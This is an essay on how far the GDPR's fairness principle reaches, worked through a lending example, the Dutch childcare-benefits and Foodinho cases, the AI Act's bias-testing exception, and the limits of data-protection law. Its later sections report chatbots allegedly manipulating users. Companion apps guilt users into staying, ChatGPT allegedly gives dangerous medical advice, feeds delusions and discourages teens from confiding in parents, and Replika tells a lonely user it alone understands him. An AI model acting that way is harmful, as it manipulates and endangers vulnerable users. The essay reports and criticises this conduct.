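Discrimination law protects people from worse treatment connected with characteristics such as ethnicity, sex, religion, disability or age. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with the characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU directives prohibit discrimination based on ethnicity or sex in services such as lending. For religion, disability, age and sexual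 orientation, they cover only work, but national laws often cover services too.

Group fairness is a statistical comparison of a system's decisions or errors across groups. It can reveal a gap, but it is not enough to determine whether the gap is acceptable.

| | Fairness in the GDPR | Discrimination law | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the controller treat this person fairly in using her data? | Does a protected characteristic put someone at an unjustified disadvantage? | Do decisions or errors differ between groups? |
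| Whom it covers | Anyone whose data the controller processes | People with a characteristic that the law names | Any groups the analyst chooses |
| Who decides | A data-protection authority or a court | Usually a court | Whoever runs the test |

A lender that misleads all its applicants in the same way treats them unfairly without discriminating. A loan officer who refuses one man because he is Roma discriminates against him, although a single refusal barely changes the approval rate for Roma applicants. A wide gap in approval rates between groups may be lawful if the lender can justify the rule that causes it.

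### An example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose that 1,000 people from two ethnic groups applied to the lender last year, and that we know which of them were creditworthy, meaning they would have repaid a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Creditworthy applicants | 480 | 100 |
| Approved applicants | 400 | 60 |
| Approved applicants who are creditworthy | 360 | 50 |
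| **Approval rate** | 400 ÷ 800 = 50% | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% |
| **Share of creditworthy applicants rejected** | 120 ÷ 480 = 25% | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
| **Share of approved applicants who are creditworthy** | 360 ÷ 400 = 90% | 50 ÷ 60 = 83% |

Part of the difference in approval rates has an innocent explanation, since 60% of group A are creditworthy but only 50% of group B. A model that made no mistakes would approve those shares. The difference in wrongful rejections is more troubling. The lender turned away 50 creditworthy people in group B, but would have turned away 25 if it had wrongly rejected creditworthy people at the same rate as in group A.

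The lender's data protection could still be faultless. It may have a lawful basis for processing every application, valid consent for optional data, a clear privacy notice and encrypted records, and it may have given everyone it refused an accurate explanation. The gap in approval rates could come from the points the model deducts for moving home, if members of group B tend to have shorter tenancies. Each of them would lose the same number of points as someone in group A who had moved as often, so no individual file would look odd. If the lender had never recorded anyone's ethnicity, an auditor who read all 1,000 files could not calculate the approval rate for each group.

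The GDPR comes closest to addressing group fairness in recital 71, which is quoted in *GDPR provisions*, a guide from the PANELFIT research project. The recital says that a controller that profiles people should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and prevent discriminatory effects based on ethnic origin, religion, health and similar characteristics. But the recital is not binding, and it doesn't specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap between groups. The lender may not have intended to disadvantage group B, but once it learns that its mistakes fall twice as heavily on one group, it owes those applicants at least a serious attempt to find out why.

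### Measures that disagree

The model treats group B worse when judged by approval rates or wrongful rejections. However, approved members of group B are less likely to repay than approved members of group A, which makes the lender seem more lenient towards group B. With only 60 approvals in group B, this difference in repayment could easily be due to chance, but the measures would still conflict in a larger sample with the same percentages.

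The lender could lower the pass mark for group B until it approved 100 of the 200 applicants. Suppose that 75 of those 100 are creditworthy. The lender now approves 50% of applicants in each group and rejects 25% of the creditworthy ones. But only 75% of approved applicants in group B are creditworthy, compared with 90% in group A, and this gap has grown from 7 points to 15. An auditor will prefer the new version of the system if they compare approval rates or wrongful rejections, and the old one if they compare how many approved applicants repay.

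The conflict follows from arithmetic. The odds that an approved applicant is creditworthy equal the odds for the whole group multiplied by how many times likelier the model is to approve a creditworthy applicant than one who is not. In group A, the group odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The model approves 75% of creditworthy applicants and 12.5% of the others (40 of 320), which makes approval six times likelier for the creditworthy. Multiplying 1.5 by 6 gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. In group B, the group odds are 1. If the model had the same error rates there as in group A, the odds for approved applicants would be 6 to 1, or about 86%. The approval rate would be about 44%, which also differs from group A's.

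The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a general version of this result in 2017. When groups differ in their share of creditworthy people, no model that makes mistakes can equalise both kinds of error and the reliability of its approvals. A manager who asks for "a fair model" therefore has to decide which differences matter most. Wrongly refusing someone is probably the worse mistake when the loan is cheap and helps people start a business, but approving too many people may be worse when the loan is expensive and ruins those who can't repay. The lower pass mark would give loans to 25 more creditworthy people in group B, but also to 15 more people who would fail to repay.

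In practice the lender wouldn't have all these figures, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. To estimate this, it could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the pass mark, or ask a credit agency how rejected applicants repaid loans elsewhere. The second method means collecting more personal data about people who aren't its customers. Either way, the lender would need to know which group each applicant belongs to.

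### The Dutch childcare-benefits case

Regulators have nonetheless used the GDPR against discrimination, most famously in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. Parents in the Netherlands who pay for childcare can apply to the tax office for an allowance. From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model with dozens of indicators to estimate which applications were likely to contain errors. Each month an employee reviewed the 100 applications with the highest risk scores. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it could raise an applicant's risk score in combination with other indicators.

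The tax office also searched its records by nationality when looking for organised fraud. After one tip in 2014, it requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, including those who were also Dutch. The request returned data on 6,074 people who had applied for childcare allowance.

The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister, who was responsible for the tax office, €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). It held that fairness in Article 5 excludes processing that conflicts with fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. It considered the use of nationality discriminatory if four conditions were all met:

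1. The cases were comparable in the relevant respects.
2. The tax office distinguished between them.
3. The distinction led to worse treatment.
4. The distinction had no reasonable and objective justification.

The nationality indicator met all four. Many foreign parents are entitled to the allowance, so lacking a Dutch passport was a poor sign of an incorrect application. The authority suggested a more accurate indicator based on whether someone was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or a holder of a valid residence permit.

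The Dutch data protection authority did not fine the tax office separately for unfairness, because it was already punishing the same conduct as unlawful processing. It did increase two of the three fines to €1 million each because of the discrimination. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax office's unlawful use of an algorithm had infringed people's right to equal treatment, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. In April 2022 the authority fined the tax office another €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, many of whom the tax office had wrongly labelled as fraudsters, the news agency AP reported in *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

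This is strong evidence that the GDPR can apply to discrimination. The authority could act even though an employee reviewed the applications the model selected and nationality is not special category data. A firm that used nationality in the same way could not reasonably claim to comply with the GDPR.

But the authority acted late. In 2012 it had advised the government to stop recording dual nationality where this was unnecessary. When the authority asked about this in July 2017, the tax office's director-general replied that it held no such data on Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select them for extra checks. In May 2018 the benefits system still recorded the dual nationality of 1.4 million people. The tax office admitted only in April 2019 that the director-general's statements were wrong or incomplete. By the time the authority imposed the fine, in November 2021, the model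 had not used nationality for three years. The Dutch government had already resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The fine also addressed only part of what happened to the parents. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros and spent years in serious financial trouble. The amounts were so large partly because the tax office, with the courts' support, had long interpreted benefits law to mean that a small error could cost a family its whole allowance. A Dutch parent whom the tax office ruined over a missing payment record had a serious grievance unrelated to nationality.

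The authority's task was also easier because the tax office had used nationality openly. The authority assessed whether this was justified and did not have to compare how often the model wrongly flagged different groups. If the lender's model penalises group B indirectly, by counting moves between rented flats against applicants, an authority could read the full list of inputs without noticing anything wrong.

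### A score for delivery riders

The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Foodinho, which runs the delivery platform Glovo in Italy, to check its algorithm's results. Foodinho gave its riders an "excellence score", and those with higher scores could book shifts before the others. According to the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, work during high-demand hours and productivity on the platform each made up 35% of the score, customer ratings 15%, orders delivered 10%, and ratings from the businesses whose goods the riders delivered 5%.

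In June 2021 the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. According to the Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the company had not told riders about the scoring, had not carried out a DPIA, and had not given them a way to reach a human or contest automated decisions. The Garante ordered Foodinho to check regularly that its algorithms' results were accurate and fair, and to prevent discriminatory use of customer ratings. It based part of this order on an Italian law against discrimination on delivery platforms.

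However, the Garante found that the company had breached the fairness principle by failing to inform the riders properly. It did not list discrimination among the breaches, so its order required the company to check for discrimination in future without establishing whether any had occurred.

In a case brought by three trade unions, the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) held under discrimination law that two of the criteria Foodinho used to score its delivery riders indirectly discriminated against some of them. The score rewarded riders for making many deliveries and for working around dinner time at weekends and on public holidays. This disadvantaged riders whose age, disability or family duties made it harder to keep up, as well as Jewish riders who observe the Sabbath. The unions did not have to name any rider who had lost work. Foodinho could have tried to justify the criteria by a business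 need, but it argued instead that they protected the riders.

Nobody disputed that Foodinho did not know its riders' personal circumstances, such as their religions or disabilities. The court saw the company's lack of interest as part of the problem, although data protection usually favours knowing less about people. Foodinho made riders compete for shifts while deliberately ignoring what held some of them back, and the court called the system "blind".

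Discrimination law had also produced a ruling sooner. In December 2020, a Bologna court found that the shift-booking system of Deliveroo, a competitor of Foodinho, was discriminatory, and Nardocci (2021) places the Garante's order in the line of that ruling. A Milan court annulled the Garante's fine against Foodinho because it came to 7.29% of the company's turnover, above the 4% limit. As Resta (2023) explains in *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*, Italy's highest court overturned the annulment in September 2023 because the fixed ceiling of €20 million applied to a company of Foodinho's size. The Garante then fined Foodinho €5 million in 2024. According to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024), it again ordered the company to prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback.

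Data protection can even hinder workers. Four riders sued Foodinho over their employment status and their pay from 2019 to 2025, and the judge asked for records of their shifts and the incentive system. According to LaPresse's *Work, Glovo in court* (2026), the manager for Italy told the court that the company had deleted the data on its privacy officer's instructions. The company said the records no longer existed because it had abolished the incentive system. The GDPR lets firms keep data they need for legal claims, so it probably did not require this deletion.

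A fair score would not have fixed the riders' low pay either. When the company came under judicial control in a labour-exploitation case, L'Indipendente's *Caporalato e sfruttamento* (2026) reported that Milan prosecutors had found that 75% of the riders in a sample earned less than the poverty threshold. In August 2026 the prosecutors opposed lifting that control, according to the union USB.

### Why a bias test may need sensitive data

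Sex and age are not special category data, so the lender can compare women with men, or older applicants with younger ones, without relying on an exception in Article 9. It still needs a lawful basis for the test. Article 9 does restrict data about ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation, even though discrimination law protects people on these grounds.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023) that leaving ethnicity out of a model does not make its results independent of ethnicity, because other data can stand in for it. A postcode, for instance, often indicates a person's social and economic status. In *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (2025), they give the example of a Dutch education agency whose system used age, type of education and distance, all of which can have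 a hidden link with ethnicity. A tester could detect this by checking how well those facts, alone or combined, predict ethnicity, but would first need to know the ethnicity of some of the people concerned.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe two main exceptions to Article 9's ban on processing special category data, and neither works well for a lender that wants to test for discrimination. The first is explicit consent. An applicant may worry that declining to state her ethnicity will count against her, and then her consent is not free. If the lender makes it easy to decline, the people who answer may not be typical of their group. The second exception requires an EU or national law that permits the processing. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that in many circumstances the GDPR prohibits organisations from using special category data to test for discrimination.

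A lender that obeyed Article 9 might have been unable to find out that it rejected half of the creditworthy applicants in group B. This is awkward for the identity claim because, if the lender has an ethical duty to look for such a gap, the GDPR could stop it from doing so in the most direct way. Defenders of the claim could reply that people cannot have a duty to do what the law forbids. But the lender could still have asked for a change in the law, or looked for clues in data it was allowed to use, such as rejection rates by postcode.

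### The AI Act's exception and the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act originally dealt with this problem in Article 10(5), which Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum call a "debiasing exception" in *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*. It allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider is broadly the firm that develops a system, and a deployer is the firm that uses it. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so the vendor, as provider, could rely on the exception, but the lender, as deployer, could not, even though it was the one with the applicants.

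The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Act part of the Digital Omnibus, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may now also use special category data to test for bias. These added groups may do so only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The legislators declared detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest, which links the new article to an existing exception in Article 9 GDPR.

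| | Under Article 10(5) | Under Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor, as provider of a high-risk system | May test where strictly necessary | May test where strictly necessary |
| The lender, as deployer of a high-risk system | Not covered | May test where strictly necessary and the likely bias is serious enough |
| Firms that provide or use other AI systems | Not covered | Same as for the lender |

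Everyone who uses the exception must meet six conditions, in addition to the GDPR's other rules:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits prevent reuse, and the firm applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes);
- only authorised people have access, and the firm documents that access;
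- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- the firm records why it needed the data and why other data were not enough.

According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection bodies had recommended similar limits in their joint opinion of January 2026, asking that such processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The adopted text keeps the word "strictly".

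Article 4a permits the lender to test for bias but expressly does not require it to. The AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for systems such as credit scoring will start only in December 2027. The vendor will then have to check its training records for bias, but it never sees the lender's applicants, and the lender, which does see them, may choose not to test.

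### Better detection and new exposure

The argument for the exception is that a firm has to measure a gap before it can correct it. The Palermo ruling shows that not knowing people's circumstances can itself lead to discrimination. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius also note that an exception would fit an approach in which firms build non-discrimination into their systems from the start, as they already must do with data protection under the GDPR. Applicants in group B have the most to gain, because at present none of them can see the pattern in the lender's decisions, and a lawyer who took on one of their cases would see only one refusal.

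But a file that links names to ethnicity can harm people even if it was created for a good reason. Hackers could steal it, or another department could use it for a different purpose. The Dutch tax office kept data on dual nationality long after it should have deleted them, and used nationality to search for fraud. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, population registers that recorded religion helped the Nazis find Jewish residents. Some applicants may not want a lender to know their ethnicity, even for a good cause, and Article 4a does not require their consent for the test. The exception also does not ensure that anyone benefits, since a lender could measure the gap and do nothing about it.

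These dangers depend heavily on how many people's data the lender collects and how long it keeps the data. The lender could ask applicants for the data only after telling them its decision, store the answers apart from their files, and delete the answers after the analysis. If 60 of the 200 people in group B answered, about 30 of them would be creditworthy. The lender could then estimate the share of group B's creditworthy applicants it rejects to within about 18 percentage points, which is enough to detect a difference between 25% and 50% but not a difference of ten points. A reliable test for a small group may therefore require data on nearly all its members, so the minorities the test is supposed to protect would be the most exposed.

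Other methods might reduce the exposure further. A national statistics office that already held data on people's origins could match it with the lender's decisions and return only totals. VU Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy* notes that there are ways to analyse bias while preserving privacy, but researchers have not studied them enough. Some rely on an outside party to hold the sensitive data, which may be hard to reconcile with Article 4a's rule that no other party may access it. Under the same rule, the lender could not pass its applicants' answers to the vendor, but it could report the percentages and ask for a better model.

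On balance, when a system decides who gets a loan, a limited exception that lets the lender use sensitive data to detect bias is better than none. Undetected bias continues to do harm with every decision, while a careful lender can delete the sensitive data after a few weeks. The argument is much weaker for a system that recommends films.

If the test confirms the gap, lowering the pass mark for group B alone could itself be direct discrimination, because it would treat individual applicants differently because of their ethnicity. It would be safer to examine the deduction for moving home. The lender could ask all applicants why they moved and stop penalising anyone whose landlord had sold the flat. It could then repeat the test to see how many of the 50 wrongly rejected people would now get a loan.

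## Harms and people that data-protection law does not reach

When a lender wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, she may have to borrow at a higher rate elsewhere or give up her plan to open a shop. She loses just as much if the lender followed every rule on personal data. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg describes harm as a setback to someone's interests, for example in their health, income or reputation. Control over what others know about them is one of many such interests. Harming someone in this sense isn't always wrong, since a baker who opens a better shop across the street from another baker harms him without wronging him.

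A firm infringes the GDPR when it fails to do what a rule requires, even if this harms no one, as when the lender left its email-sorting program out of its records. A lender that exploits desperate borrowers harms them even if it handles their data correctly.

### Compensation under Article 82

Article 82 GDPR entitles people to compensation for "material or non-material damage" caused by an infringement. The leading case concerns Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, which from 2017 used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from socio-demographic criteria. The company linked one man to a particular party without his consent. It did not share this with anyone else, but he said the label had upset him and left him feeling exposed, and he claimed €1,000.

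According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-300/21* (2023), a claimant seeking compensation must show an infringement, damage, and a causal link between the two. The Court also refused to set a minimum level of seriousness for the damage, so even slight distress can count if the claimant proves it.

Later rulings have narrowed the difference between damage and infringement. The Court counts the mere loss of control over personal data as damage, even if nobody misuses the data. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the same view in November 2025, in a case about a music-streaming service whose user data had appeared on the darknet. This could make damage hard to distinguish from infringement, since many breaches deprive people of some control.

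In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the CJEU held that a person claiming compensation under the GDPR must prove that he actually suffered damage distinct from the infringement itself. A man living in Austria had subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, asked for access to his data thirteen days later, and claimed at least €1,000 when the company refused. The company argued that he regularly did this to collect compensation. The Court held that fear of misuse counts as damage only if it is well founded, and that a claimant cannot be compensated for a loss of control that he caused by handing over his data in order to create a claim.

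Article 82 covers many kinds of harm, but only harm caused by an infringement, so people harmed by a compliant firm cannot claim under it.

### AI incidents without a privacy risk

Many recorded AI incidents have no obvious connection with privacy. In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) started from 1,049 incidents in a database curated by journalism professionals. They found that AI had put users' privacy at risk in 310 of the 364 cases the database labelled as privacy issues, and in 11 of 69 drawn at random from those without the label. If that sample is typical, about 630 of the 1,049 incidents, or 60%, involved no privacy risk. The cases they set aside included bias, inaccuracy and copyright infringement.

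They sorted the remaining 321 cases into twelve types of risk, starting from Solove's 2006 taxonomy. AI made some familiar risks worse. Face recognition, for instance, needs huge numbers of faces, which encourages surveillance. It also created new versions of old risks, such as fake pornographic images of real people. The one entirely new category was physiognomy, the use of AI to guess traits such as sexual orientation from someone's appearance.

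Given the 60% figure, a firm that looks only for privacy risks seems unlikely to find most of the ways its AI might hurt people. The figure is not an estimate of how much of AI's harm lies outside privacy, because journalists do not report every incident and some incidents are far worse than others. The database snapshot also dates from August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

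### Data that are not personal

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information or to information about the dead. If a woman wrote about her brother's drinking on a public forum in 2011 and he has since died, the regulation no longer protects what she wrote about him, though national law may.

Anonymous data can still put people in danger. In 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of its users' exercise routes, without their names. Two months later an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that the map revealed the outlines of military bases in places such as Syria and Afghanistan. This made soldiers there easier to attack, including those who had never used the app. The map may not have been fully anonymous where only one person ran along a track, but the danger came mainly from the combined pattern of many people's runs.

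Suppose the lender publishes default rates by district, and the rate in one poor district is 9%, compared with 5% in the city as a whole. A supermarket chain sees the figures and cancels a planned shop there. A pensioner in the district who has never borrowed money still has to take a bus to buy fresh food. Neither company has processed any personal data about her, so she has no right under the GDPR to see the figures, object to their use or complain about them.

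Data about individuals can also fall outside the law for some of the firms that hold them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some of their comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without telling the commenters beforehand. Several commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

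Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data may not be personal data in the hands of a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had a duty to inform people when it collected their comments, because it could identify them, and this duty did not depend on whether Deloitte, the recipient, could do so. The case concerned the regulation that governs the EU's own institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. A note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, describes the ruling as explicit confirmation of a "relative" approach to personal data.

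The relative approach makes sense for access requests, which a firm would struggle to answer if it could not tell whose records it held. But the firm can still learn which kinds of people pay late without identifying anyone. If the lender sends coded records to an analytics firm, that firm may be able to produce the district figures without having any duties to the borrowers under the GDPR. The lender must still tell borrowers that it shares their data, but it has no such duty to the pensioner.

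The member states' common position on the Digital Omnibus adds standards for pseudonymisation, as White reported, but it would not extend the GDPR to cases like hers.

### Groups

Some harms fall on a group as a whole. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University took blood samples from members of the Havasupai, a Native American people, many of whom believed they were helping research on diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The university settled the resulting dispute in 2010, paying 41 members $700,000 and returning the samples.

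Better consent forms would have protected the Havasupai who gave blood, but not a Havasupai woman who gave none and still had findings about her people published by researchers she didn't know. Writers on group privacy argue that protecting individuals one by one misses such cases. Floridi compares most people to sardines, which can be saved only by protecting the whole shoal, because the net is meant to catch all of it.

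The Havasupai have a tribal council that can negotiate for them. Brent Mittelstadt pointed out in a 2017 paper on group privacy that algorithms also form ad hoc groups whose members do not know they belong together. The vendor's model creates such a group if it gives lower scores to people who fill in their applications at two in the morning. The group's members include nurses on night shifts and parents of newborn babies. They have no spokesperson, and discrimination law does not protect them as night-time applicants. Article 80 GDPR lets non-profit organisations act for data subjects, but the rights these organisations enforce belong to individuals.

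In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen explains why individual rights fit these cases badly. She distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the firm that collects her data from the horizontal relations between that person and people like her. Firms value data about one person largely because it helps them predict or influence others. Data-protection law gives a past borrower some control over her relation with the lender, but her records also affect the terms the lender offers to later applicants like her, who have no say in what she discloses. Viljoen therefore thinks that treating data as property or as an extension of the self will not solve the problem. She wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data serve the people they affect.

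This describes the problem better than the GDPR's focus on the individual, but leaves it less clear who should decide. Some Havasupai may have welcomed the research on migration, and an elected body that permitted it would have overruled the others. Viljoen's view also implies that society should sometimes collect more data, for instance to manage a drought, even if some people object. A lender cannot set up such institutions on its own, but it could show a panel of recent applicants what the model penalises before using the model.

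### A right to reasonable inferences

Suppose the lender sees that an existing customer has started paying a solicitor and a second rent. Its model infers that she is getting divorced, and the lender cuts her credit limit. She may be able to obtain the inference through an access request. But she would struggle to have it corrected, because a prediction about a divorce that has not happened is not true or false in the way that a recorded address is.

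Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt addressed this weakness in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that the Court's case law gave people little protection against conclusions that others draw about them. In 2014, for example, it had ruled that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data. They proposed a new right against "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or threaten someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a firm would have to explain:

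- why the data are an acceptable basis for it;
- why it is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference that they thought unreasonable.

The reliability condition would exclude most of the physiognomy that Lee and colleagues found. The purpose condition would protect the lender's customers more, because it also covers correct inferences. A model may identify desperate borrowers very accurately, but their desperation is not an acceptable reason to charge them more. The proposal's weak point is the word "acceptable". The customer may be outraged that the lender draws conclusions from her payments to a solicitor, while the lender regards a divorce as an ordinary financial risk. A court would have few rules for settling the disagreement.

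The EU has not adopted a general right of this kind, but its law has moved some way towards one. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data can count as special category data even if they reveal something sensitive only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian rule on publishing the names of officials' partners, which can reveal someone's sexual orientation. The later rulings on credit scores gave people a right to an explanation that helps them challenge automated decisions. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive bans lenders from using data from social networks to assess whether someone can repay, and a 2024 directive on platform work bans delivery and ride-hailing platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Outside such areas, a firm usually does not have to justify an inference until somebody asks about it.

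### Harms from what a system does

Some harms have little to do with what a firm knows about people. If the lender introduced a chatbot to advise customers on managing their debts, it might tell a man who had fallen behind on his loan to stop paying his rent until he caught up, and his landlord might evict him. The bad housing advice would have harmed him even though the chatbot had his correct balance and the lender kept it secure.

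Manipulation can involve data protection, because a system that knows someone well can exploit their particular weaknesses. But a system can also manipulate people it knows nothing about. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported that several companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, often responded to a goodbye by using guilt or other emotional pressure to get the user to stay. Such a message can keep a lonely person online for another hour even if the app has stored nothing about them.

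Other people suffer harm without using the system. If the credit-scoring model lets the lender dismiss forty loan officers, the GDPR protects their personnel files but not their jobs. The dismissals may not be wrong, but the lender could owe the officers early notice or retraining, which are matters for employment law and the lender's own ethical judgement. In Memphis, residents have objected to air pollution from gas turbines that power a data centre of the AI company xAI. A resident who develops asthma may not be a data subject of the company, and a lawful basis for training its models would not reduce the pollution.

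### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI. The states filed separately but coordinated their cases, which share counsel and contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their core allegation is that OpenAI broke laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*).

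*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa's suit accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia, and coaching people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it draws personal details out of teenagers and sometimes discourages them from sharing those details with their parents, friends or the authorities. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of those four states also said ChatGPT can spur delusions and weaken critical thinking.

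Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* lists the collection of minors' data without meaningful parental oversight alongside behavioural addiction, cognitive harm and dangerous errors.

In response to the October suits, OpenAI said that ChatGPT already has protections for children, including safeguards to reduce teenagers' exposure to content about self-harm and violence, and that teenagers use it for under 15 minutes a day on average. An average is weak evidence about the heaviest users, who are the most likely to come to harm. But the states have yet to prove their allegations.

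Suppose they are all true, and ask which of the harms would remain if OpenAI had kept every rule in the GDPR.

| Alleged harm or practice | Alleged by | With full GDPR compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting minors' data without meaningful parental oversight | Florida | Would largely disappear, at least where the company relied on consent |
| Encouraging teenagers to share personal information | Arizona | Would shrink, since the company could keep only what it needed |
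| Discouraging teenagers from telling parents or friends | Arizona | Would remain |
| Dangerous medical advice | Iowa | Would remain |
| Encouraging paranoia or delusions | Iowa and others | Would mostly remain |
| Coaching people to hurt themselves or others | Iowa | Would remain |
| Behavioural addiction and cognitive harm | Florida | Would mostly remain |

Strict limits on storing health data could prevent some of the harm from chatbots that remember earlier conversations. For example, someone who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him may become more convinced if the chatbot keeps returning to the belief. But a chatbot that forgets everything when a conversation ends can still agree with him throughout a single six-hour conversation.

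Every chatbot reply involves processing personal data, because the user's messages are about them, but the GDPR's accuracy principle applies only to the personal data and not to everything the chatbot writes. In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his sons. Holmen could rely on the accuracy principle because the false statement was about him. The principle would not have helped him if ChatGPT had given him potentially fatal misinformation about a safe dose of paracetamol.

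Consumer-protection law also has a gap. If OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT as experimental and sometimes dangerous, the charge of deception would be much weaker, even though a patient who followed the bad advice would be just as ill. California's suit, filed in November, may depend less on advertising. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk.

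### Italy's action against Replika

The Garante had acted on a similar worry more than three years earlier, in February 2023, when it ordered the American company Luka to stop processing the data of Italian users of its companion app, Replika. Luka had promoted the app as good for users' emotional well-being. The Garante feared that an app that affects people's moods could endanger children and emotionally vulnerable adults, and it noted that users had received replies unsuitable for minors.

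The Garante had to find breaches of data-protection law to act on this worry. It found that Replika had no real age check and an inadequate privacy notice, and that Luka could not base the processing of children's data on a contract, because children cannot enter into a valid one under Italian law. The Garante suspended its order in June 2023, subject to conditions. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, finding that the company had lacked a proper lawful basis and that its age checks were still deficient. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains the model behind the app.

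American officials took up the same subject without a general data-protection law. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) describes a letter from 44 state attorneys general to Luka, Replika and others about sexual conversations between chatbots and children.

The Italian case is good evidence that data-protection law can deal quickly with a new kind of product. The Garante already had the power to stop the processing, and it did not have to prove that the app had harmed anyone. But the Garante's legal grounds protected children much better than lonely adults. If Luka wrote a clear privacy notice, found a valid lawful basis and checked users' ages, the same app could keep telling a depressed 40-year-old man that it alone understood him.

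Luka also upset many adults in February 2023 by removing erotic role play from the app. Users described grief at the change in a chatbot they regarded as a partner. The GDPR did not require the company to keep the chatbot's personality the same, whether or not it should have let users become so attached.

### Reading "rights and freedoms" broadly

A defender of the GDPR can reply that this view of the regulation is too narrow. Article 1 states that it protects people's "fundamental rights and freedoms", of which data protection is only one. Recital 4 adds that processing should be "designed to serve mankind", and mentions freedom of thought and the right to a fair trial. The damage listed in recital 85 includes physical harm, discrimination, financial loss and "any other significant economic or social disadvantage". On this reading, the GDPR is meant to protect both the evicted borrower and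 the man with delusions.

The reply is right about which harms count. If the lender unlawfully discloses a customer's debts and he loses his job as a result, he can claim the lost wages as well as compensation for the loss of privacy. But Article 82 requires an infringement. To help the evicted borrower, a court would have to hold that giving him bad advice was itself unfair processing of his data. It would also have to stretch the definition of personal data to cover the pensioner, who was not in the lender's figures.

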